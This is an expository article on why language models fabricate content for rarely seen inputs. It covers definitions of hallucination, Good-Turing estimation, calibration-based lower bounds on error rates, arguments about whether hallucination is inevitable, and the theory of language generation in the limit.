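# Why language models fabricate text on inputs poorly covered by their training data

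## What counts as an unfamiliar input and as fabricated text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which words come next. An unfamiliar input is a prompt that asks for something this training data covers thinly or not at all. The model usually responds with fluent, specific text that has nothing to support it. Most of the research literature calls this hallucination.

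In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

### How a prompt becomes text

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a score $u_l$ for every token $l$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities for the next token:

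$$p(\text{next token}=l)=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

Here $t$ is the temperature. At $t=1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Lowering $t$ concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly.

A decoding procedure then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ, which is presumably why one prompt produced three different birthdays. Either way, the procedure adds the token to the sequence, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a token that marks the end of the text.

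Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because exponentials are always positive, and its division step makes the probabilities sum to one. Every possible prompt, including gibberish, therefore gets a full set of next-token probabilities, and the model has no separate output to signal that it lacks relevant information. It produces "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens likely enough to be chosen over the alternatives. They also have to be chosen early, because once the model has written the first digit of a date, the likely continuations are more digits.

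Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that in some contexts one or a few candidates for the next token hold nearly all the probability, while in others it is spread over tens or hundreds of reasonable ones. A flat distribution can mean either that many continuations would be fine, as with the first noun of a story, or that exactly one is right and the model didn't learn which one in training, as with a stranger's birthday.

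This explains why a model produces some output, but not why that output is wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue against blaming errors on the word-by-word procedure. They note that any probability distribution over whole texts implies a distribution of completions for every opening that can occur under it, and that people also speak one word at a time.

Training usually has two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict text from a very large, broad corpus. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards, typically so that it follows instructions and answers questions instead of continuing a document.

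Users can also specify a task in the prompt without further training, so the model's weights stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, classifies prompts by how many worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, while a few-shot prompt has some examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests. The terms are meant to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

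### Four ways for training to miss an input

Some prompts ask for real facts, such as Kalai's birthday, that the training data mentions rarely or never. These prompts have a correct answer, which the model could in principle have learned.

Other prompts are about things that do not exist. The hallucination benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about a made-up Hong Kong bookshop, Storyhouse, and a made-up animal, *Penapis lusitanica*. More training data would not supply the details, so the right response is to abstain or question the premise.

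An input can also be unfamiliar in form while its subject is ordinary. Typos are the simplest case. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put one typo into each of 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos. (These are wrong picks from a given list of options. They show that garbling costs accuracy, and leave open whether it also leads to made-up details.)

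Finally, an input can be unfamiliar because fine-tuning never included that kind of request. For example, a user might paste a table into a model fine-tuned only on short trivia questions and ask for the columns in a different order. The request would be unfamiliar even though its subject is not obscure. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that broad pretraining increases coverage, but the task rule, prompt style or tool interface can still change.

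*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that models tend to give plausible falsehoods when a query falls outside the pretraining data, and nonsense when it falls outside the fine-tuning data. A natural explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer. A model trained on thousands of biographies learns to include a birthplace, a school and a career, and it still includes them when it lacks the facts. A model that hasn't learned the form may garble even well-known facts.

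Kang and colleagues state this contrast as background. In their experiments, they vary how fine-tuning treats unfamiliar examples but deliberately keep every test query in a familiar format, so the claim about nonsense has less evidence behind it. Nonsense is also less of a concern, because readers can usually spot it, unlike a plausible wrong date.

### Support, fabrication, invention and novelty

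Fabrication is fluent, specific content that a model presents as fact without support. A statement has support if the prompt, the documents that come with it, or facts established in the training data justify it.

Neither definition mentions truth, and the literature is divided on whether it should. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, starts from plausible but nonfactual content, which means judging output against the real world. Bang and colleagues instead judge output against the prompt and the training data, and treat factual accuracy as a separate matter. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and that answers "Tokyo" when asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false, because the Paris games had taken place by then, but the training data supports it. Fabricated text can also be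 true. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, and the correct guess is still a fabrication.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use "hallucination" for incorrect content, self-contradictory content, and content without a reliable basis. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. A test that checks only whether answers are correct will mark the Tokyo answer wrong and the lucky birthday guess right. For obscure facts, judging by correctness and judging by support mostly give the same result, since an unsupported guess among many possibilities is nearly always false. Kalai and colleagues get a similar agreement by assuming that the training data contains no errors, so a false statement can't have support in it.

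Invention is new content that the task asks for or allows, such as a plot, a hypothesis, or a use for a made-up word. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a real woman who kept a lighthouse on a small Scottish island in the 1930s, and almost nothing about her is in print. The model writes, "She was born in Aberdeen in 1902 and trained as a nurse before she took the post." This is a fabrication, because nothing supports it and the user will take it as fact. If the user adds that the keeper is a character in a novel they are planning, the same sentence is an invention.

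Whether an invented sentence counts as fabrication depends on whether it is meant as a true claim. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution's honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both sides know are not such claims, as in brainstorming and role-play. Bang and colleagues likewise say in a footnote that a model writing fiction *should* be able to make up facts.

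The border can run through the middle of a single response. A hypothesis about why a drug failed is an invention if the user asked for hypotheses; a made-up journal article cited in its favour is a fabrication. And if the novelist's own notes say that the keeper came from Leith, the sentence about Aberdeen contradicts the prompt, which is a fault even in fiction. (Bang and colleagues call a conflict with the prompt *intrinsic* hallucination, and a conflict with the training data *extrinsic*.)

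Text is novel if it did not appear in the training data, whether or not it is correct. The correct product of two long numbers is probably novel, and so is a wrong one. A model that avoided all novelty would never fabricate, but it could only repeat its training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a framework for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, classifies answers separately by whether the training data contained their content and whether they are correct. The framework's term for correct answers whose content was absent is "systematic generalization".

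### Why coverage is hard to measure

The standard technical term for an unfamiliar input is *out-of-distribution*. It is hard to show that an input is out-of-distribution for current models, as Suresh and colleagues say of models with massive pretraining. Llama's training data, for example, must include many typos, because the web is full of them. To get inputs that were certainly unfamiliar, the researchers trained a toy model of 25 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos, and then added typos to the test text.

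Developers' secrecy about training data makes it harder to tell whether an input is unfamiliar to a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about, and that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Models with downloadable weights are not much better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. California and the European Union have disclosure laws, but these ask for summaries, as Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. A summary won't show whether the training data includes a particular person, such as a lighthouse keeper.

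For the few models that are fully open, researchers can check directly whether something appears in the training data. Ye and colleagues searched the entire pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model family, for exact matches of entity names. They wrote multiple-choice questions about frequent entities and about entities that occur exactly once, and compared these with questions about events after 25 March 2025, the models' release cutoff. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 80 to 83% of the questions on seen content and about 44% on unseen content. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers filtered the questions. To remove facts that the models might have picked up before the cutoff, they dropped every question about later events that any of three OLMo 2 models had answered correctly in open-ended form, even once in eleven attempts.

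When researchers can't directly check how well the training data covers an input, they use proxies. The most common is how often the training data, or a similar corpus, mentions an entity. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. As the count rose from about ten to ten thousand, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large multilingual model, rose from 25% to above 55%. The link is probably causal, because when they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents, it did much worse on questions that had originally had many such documents.

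Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer is a noisy measure of coverage. In a hand check of 300 questions, with one counted document for each, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Simpler counts, of only the subject or only the answer, stopped tracking accuracy when the pair occurred together fewer than five times, and these rare pairs are the cases that matter here. Counts from five different corpora agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, which is some justification for using a public corpus to estimate coverage in a secret one. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, with warnings. Bang and colleagues use a less direct measure, grading Wikipedia pages by harmonic centrality, which is higher when fewer links separate a page from the rest.

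A proxy for how often something appears in training data can be inaccurate. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on assigning codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical concepts, and compared the rate of made-up codes with how often each concept came up in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation was −0.04. This could mean that frequency matters little for this task, but the count may also be a poor measure of how often a given code appeared in training data, because hospital notes are mostly private and name conditions without giving the numeric codes.

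Using made-up names removes the need to count how often a name appears in the training data. Bang and colleagues chose them because training sets differ between models, but something confirmed not to exist has support in none of them. Such tests are somewhat less realistic, though. A question about an imaginary bookshop contains a false premise, and a model that is bad at challenging premises might still be reasonably good at recognising the limits of its knowledge about real people. The names also aren't wholly unfamiliar, since *lusitanica*, for example, is a real species name meaning "Portuguese".

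Kang and colleagues measure unfamiliarity from the model's answers instead of its training data. They give the base model a few-shot prompt with the question, sample twelve answers, and rate the question as more unfamiliar the more of those answers are wrong. This works for any model whose base version is available and needs no access to the training corpus. But it can't distinguish between a fact that was missing from the corpus, a fact that was present but that the model didn't learn, and a question that is simply hard. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got about one in five questions wrong on web passages from its own training data.

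## Proofs that rarely seen facts lead to errors

When facts follow no pattern, pretraining discourages a model from leaving out the ones it lacks. Several theorems show why, and they quantify how often the resulting base model errs. They build on the old statistical problem of estimating from a sample how much the sample has missed.

### Good-Turing estimation

Suppose a librarian copies ten statements of people's birthdays from old newspapers. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about people who appear only once. Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next statement will be about someone new. The estimate is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, which here is 3/10.

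This works because a statement removed at random can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its subject is new if that person appears in none of the other nine statements, which is true for three of the ten.

The probability of meeting something unseen is the *missing mass*. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), includes a guarantee with explicit constants. For $N$ independent samples, the estimate differs from the missing mass by at most

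$$\frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For a million samples and $\gamma=0.01$, this is about 0.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any distribution, so the librarian doesn't need to know how unevenly newspapers cover people.

### Why calibrated models guess about unseen facts

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They call a piece of information that may be true or false a *factoid*, and their theorem covers only arbitrary factoids, whose truth no rule can determine. One example is that a person named Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read about that lunch can't work out whether it happened.

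The theorem also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$, the factoids that it generates with probability $z$ appear in real text with probability $z$ on average. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over factoids because calibration over tokens means little. A trigram model, which chooses each word based on the previous two, is calibrated over tokens but mostly writes gibberish.

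Suppose that 20% of the factoids in new text are facts missing from the training data. A model that never generated unseen factoids would be miscalibrated, because it would give zero probability to a group that makes up 20% of the factoids in real text. About 20% of the factoids that a calibrated model generates must therefore be unseen. Because the model can't distinguish true unseen factoids from false ones, and there are far more false ones, nearly all of that 20% is false.

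The formal version holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}_b(g,p)-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\gamma}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\gamma)}{N}}$$

- $g(H)$ is the probability that the model generates a false factoid.
- $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, $N$.
- $\mathrm{Mis}_b(g,p)$ is the miscalibration, from 0 to 1. It compares $g$, the distribution of factoids in the model's output, with $p$, their distribution in real text, after sorting factoids into $b$ groups by how probable the model makes them and averaging $p$ within each group.
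- $s$ measures how rare truth is: there are at least $e^s$ false factoids for every true one.

At $\gamma=0.01$, the last two terms are $300e^{-s}$ and about $6.2/\sqrt{N}$, so they are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large.

The setting is favorable to the model. The training documents are independent samples, contain no falsehoods and have at most one factoid each, and there are no prompts. The strongest assumption is regularity, meaning that after training every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true. People who eat the same lunch every day violate this assumption, and a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions of the result that allow some irregularity. Despite their paper's title, they warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since training after pretraining can reduce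 hallucination while making calibration worse.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and errors. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on film records with six fields such as actor, director and year. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. Models with longer contexts made fewer errors, so some of the bigram models' errors must come from their short context.

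Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without changing the share of one-off facts. In experiments that included fine-tuned language models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. These results are fairly good evidence that calibration itself contributes to the errors.

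### From generating text to classifying it

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound in their 2025 preprint and the later *Nature* article. They compare generating valid text with the apparently easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal V$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal E$ of errors. Let $p$ be the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and let $\hat p$ be the model's distribution. The classification test presents a text drawn from $p$ half the time, and an error picked uniformly at random the other half. Any language model can take this test: classify a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong, and $\mathrm{err}$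 for the probability that the model generates an error. Then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to texts above the threshold and the total that $p$ gives to the same texts.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, while the error appears in the test with probability only $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$. Every such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

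Suppose the classifier instead rejects valid texts that make up 20% of $p$, and so 10% of the test. Calibration then requires the model to put about 20% of its own probability below the threshold too, give or take $\delta$. Little of this can be on valid texts, because there are only $|\mathcal V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest, at least $20\%-|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|-\delta$, must be on errors.

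We can expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining, because pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log\hat p(x)$ over training texts. If we multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor $s$ (unrelated to the earlier $s$) and rescale so that the total is one again, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ at $s=1$ has size exactly $\delta$. So if $\delta$ isn't zero, a slight change of $s$ lowers the loss, which means that training has not yet minimised the loss of a model flexible enough to make this change.

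The empirical support is less direct. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, and that the version after reinforcement learning was less so. But Kalai and Vempala note that this is calibration over the answer options, not over statements the model generates.

The bound keeps the same form when prompts are included. Each prompt $c$ has its own set $\mathcal V_c$ of valid responses and set $\mathcal E_c$ of errors, and $\max_c|\mathcal V_c|/\min_c|\mathcal E_c|$ replaces $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$.

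### The birthday example in numbers

Suppose the training data does not contain a certain person's birthday. Training would have produced the same model whatever the date was, so we can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. A classifier that accepts all 365 dates accepts every wrong one, and a classifier that rejects them all rejects the right one. Each gets half the test wrong, and so, on average, does a classifier that accepts only some dates. Doubling this rate gives an error rate near one for unseen people, and Good-Turing estimation gives the probability that an unseen person comes up.

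Kalai and colleagues define the *singleton rate*, $\mathrm{sr}$, as the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. Abstentions such as "I don't know" count as valid responses but not as answers. With probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has.

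They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is, with the same probability, at most

$$\mathrm{sr}-\frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c|\mathcal E_c|+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms show how much data this takes. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so $2/364$ subtracts only about 0.5 percentage points, and the term with $\sqrt N$ matters more. The table assumes perfect calibration ($\delta=0$).

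| Birthday statements in training ($N$) | Value of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ | Lower bound on error rate | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

A hundred million birthday statements is a plausible guess for a corpus that covers much of the web, and at that size the guaranteed minimum error rate is close to 20%. With a million statements the minimum is below 10%, and with fewer than about 330,000 the proof guarantees nothing. This is a limit of the proof technique, so a calibrated model trained on a small corpus could still have a true error rate close to 20%.

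The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Every statement about Einstein counts toward the total, so a corpus could mention most people only once and still have a low singleton rate. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each question comes up in training, so someone who asks only about obscure people will see far more errors.

The proof uses the people who appear once in the training data to estimate how often people who never appeared will come up. The model doesn't necessarily make errors about the people who appear once. The calibrated algorithm in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear once. For an unseen person, it abstains as often as real text would and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random, so all its errors are about people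 it has never seen. Real models memorise imperfectly, so they also make errors about some facts that appear once.

The algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated base model learns how often writers decline to answer a question, rather than learning to decline when its own training data lacks the answer.

### Patterns, poor models and unfamiliar prompts

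Base models rarely misspell words or leave brackets open, which is consistent with the classification bound. Spelling and brackets follow rules that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is small and the lower bound is close to zero or negative. Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled photographs, but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture. A model can avoid errors on a novel sentence if such a rule determines whether the sentence is valid, as with the inequality $572<120523$.

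A model can still make many errors when the singleton theorem's bound is low. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most academic references should appear several times in the training data and the singleton rate should be low. Yet made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The general bound allows for this, because a model that represents a subject badly will also classify texts about it badly.

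Kalai and colleagues illustrate poor representation by a model with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both follow the words "out of", so the model must be wrong at least half the time, however often it has seen both sentences. Counting letters is a modern example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and got 1. V3 probably had difficulty because models process tokens instead of letters.

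Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift, where prompts differ substantially from the training distribution, as a separate cause of errors. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Kalai and Vempala give an example of a prompt with no factual completion, which begins by introducing the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami.

The theorems assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. Under this assumption, an unseen birthday is unfamiliar only because that particular question never came up in training. The singleton theorem also assumes that every prompt has a correct answer, so it doesn't cover questions about made-up bookshops and animals, and it doesn't specifically address typos or unfamiliar kinds of request. Kalai and colleagues call the shared prompt distribution unrealistic and expect even more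 errors without it. That expectation is reasonable for strange prompts, but they don't prove it, and users who asked only about celebrities would see fewer errors.

### Abstention, and which false answer appears

A miscalibrated model can avoid the errors that the bound would otherwise require. In the birthday example with 100 million statements, an error rate of zero requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.18. A model can reach this harmlessly by answering "I don't know" about every unseen person, which is much more often than its training text does. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training, the stage after pretraining, could in principle eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame its persistence on benchmarks that score an abstention no better than a wrong answer.

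So the theorems explain why a base model tends to err, but not why a fine-tuned model still does. They also don't predict *which* false answer will appear, because the bound applies to the total probability of all errors, however it is divided among them. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named a closed-end investment fund whose name doesn't fit the letters. The theory also assumes fluency, since it starts from a set of texts that are already plausible.

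### Are such errors inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory instead of statistics to argue that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. They define a ground truth $f$ that gives exactly one correct output for every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with $f$ on at least one input.

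They then construct an $f$ that every model on a list gets wrong. They number the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number the possible inputs. They choose $f$ on input 0 to be anything except model 0's output, $f$ on input 1 to be anything except model 1's output, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they instead choose $f$ on input $i$ to differ from the outputs of all models numbered 0 to $i$. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on input 5 and on every later input.

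This is a diagonal argument, the method Cantor used to prove that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. It applies to any computable model, whatever its architecture or training data. Cossio argues from this result for trying to reduce hallucination instead of eliminating it, and for relying on external aids such as document retrieval. The result doesn't support the second conclusion, because a model combined with a retrieval system is still a computer program and the same argument applies to it.

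Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never hallucinates by their definition, but it does by the definition of Xu and colleagues, because "I don't know" differs from the one output that $f$ defines as correct. The two results are therefore compatible, and the two groups disagree about whether failing to answer should count as hallucinating. It shouldn't count if fabrication means presenting unsupported content as fact.

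Another problem with applying the diagonal argument to real models is that its ground truth is constructed only to contradict the models on the list. Nothing suggests that birthdays or capital cities are determined this way. The argument also doesn't connect errors with rarity, as an explanation of fabrication on unfamiliar inputs must.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs for some ground truth, but point out that infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, if a positive whole number is picked at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, and so on, the chance of picking a number above 20 is less than one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. Suzuki, He and colleagues prove that with enough good-quality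 training data, some algorithm can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the ground truth is.

The proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. Very long questions are rare, so collecting nearly all the short ones is enough. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula requires more than $10^{30}$ training pairs. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical and show that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions about language. They conclude that practical failures come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit established by the diagonal argument.

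This reply doesn't refute the singleton bound. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data and the real world have the same distribution, and the errors they predict arise because the sample is finite. Suzuki and colleagues mistakenly describe the result as being about training data that differs from the real world, and set it aside. More data helps because the missing mass shrinks as a sample from a fixed distribution grows, but it may shrink slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items in a collection are very common and most are rare, the fraction of distinct items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows.

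Suzuki and colleagues count an empty string as a hallucination unless the ground truth accepts it. If only unsupported claims count as hallucinations, Rote Memorizer never hallucinates, even with very little data, but it also never produces an answer that wasn't in its training data.

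## Proofs about producing new text without errors

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a task in which a generator must output valid text that is absent from its examples. Rote Memorizer would fail this task. Because success requires new text, the theory bears directly on whether new text can be kept free of errors.

### Generation in the limit

A *language* in this model is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements of some kind. The generator has a list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$ and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, $K$, as the target. It then reveals the strings of $K$ one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears.

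After each step $t$, the generator outputs a string. It *generates in the limit* if, after some time $t^*$, every output belongs to $K$ but not to $S_t$, the set of strings revealed so far. The generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid.

In Mark Gold's 1967 version of this game, the learner has to name the target itself. Gold and later Dana Angluin showed that this task, *identification in the limit*, is impossible for most interesting collections of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The languages that computer programs can recognise form such a collection.

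Suppose the only candidates are the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the sample so far is 4, 8, 12, which fits both. The generator can output 16, 20, 24 and so on forever without an error, because multiples of four are valid either way. But if the target is the even numbers, this strategy misses 2, 6, 10 and every other even number not divisible by four. Outputting 6 would produce a new, valid number if the target is the even numbers, but an error if it is the multiples of four.

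If the only candidates are the even numbers and the multiples of four, the generator can produce multiples of four until a number such as 2 or 6 appears, then switch to all even numbers. Such a number must eventually appear if the target is the even numbers, so the generator ends up covering the whole target in either case. If the target is the multiples of four, though, the examples seen so far never rule out a later switch.

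### Why generation is always possible

Generating from the first candidate on the list that fits the sample can fail. Suppose the even numbers come first on the list and the target is the multiples of four. Every revealed number is even, so the generator never rejects the even numbers and can go on forever producing numbers like 6, which is not a multiple of four.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by preferring smaller candidates. They call a candidate *critical* at step $t$ if it contains the whole sample $S_t$ and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains the sample. At step $t$, the generator considers the first $t$ candidates, takes the critical one furthest down the list, and outputs a new string from it.

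To see why this works, suppose the target $K$ is at position $z$, with finitely many candidates before it. If one of them doesn't contain all of $K$, it lacks some string of $K$, and the adversary rules it out by revealing that string. Once all such candidates are ruled out, the remaining earlier ones all contain $K$, so $K$ is critical from then on. Any critical candidate later in the list must be a subset of $K$. So once the generator's search has also reached position $z$, it draws on $K$ or a subset of $K$, and every output is valid.

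The outputs before that point can be wrong. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each candidate is an arithmetic progression plus an arbitrary finite set of other integers. No sample guarantees that any other number belongs to the target, because the whole sample could have come from the arbitrary set. The generator can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and continuing with the same spacing, so that after 3 and 7 it outputs 11. Its outputs can be wrong while either of those two numbers comes from the arbitrary set, and are correct after that. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare these early errors to hallucination, because the output fits a candidate that is still possible but is not the actual target.

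The generator can't generally detect when the early period is over. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that must eventually certify, from the sample alone, that their current outputs are valid. It proves that this is strictly harder than settling permanently on a valid set of outputs, because for some collections a generator can settle on such a set but can't certify it.

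There may also be no limit on how long the early period lasts. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) considers the collection of all languages that leave out only finitely many strings. For any number of steps, some target language in this collection leaves out everything the generator has output by then. For finite collections, however, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can state in advance how many distinct examples are enough. For the collection made up of the even numbers and the multiples of four, that number is zero.

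### Validity against breadth

The generator in the proof keeps its output valid by switching to smaller and smaller candidate languages, so it may produce only a narrow part of the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator can avoid this.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that it usually isn't, under a strict definition of breadth. They replace the adversary's list with $n$ random samples from the target and look at the trained generator's *support*, the set of all strings it has any chance of producing. A generator is consistent if, with probability approaching one as $n$ grows, its support contains only unseen strings of $K$. It has breadth if, again with probability approaching one, its support contains *all* the unseen strings of $K$. A generator with both properties satisfies

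$$\mathrm{supp}(\mathcal G_n)=K\setminus S_n$$

where $\mathcal G_n$ is the trained generator and $S_n$ is its training sample.

They prove that no generator that writes token by token can have both properties for a collection that is impossible to identify in the limit. The idea is that such a generator would give away too much. For any unseen string, one could check whether the generator is able to produce it and so learn whether it belongs to $K$. That would be enough to identify $K$, which is impossible by assumption. (This proof requires that a program can decide which strings are in the support, as it can for token-by-token generators. Later proofs removed the requirement for a slightly different class of collections.)

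To show the conflict, the list needs more languages than the even numbers and the multiples of four. For every cutoff $c$, we add the language that consists of the multiples of four and all even numbers up to $c$. Suppose the adversary starts revealing the language with cutoff 10. A generator with both properties must eventually settle on exactly that language, which excludes 14. The adversary then reveals 14 and continues with cutoff 14 until the generator has settled again, then reveals 18, and so on. In the end the adversary has revealed every even number, so the target is the even numbers, but the generator has wrongly excluded some of them infinitely often.

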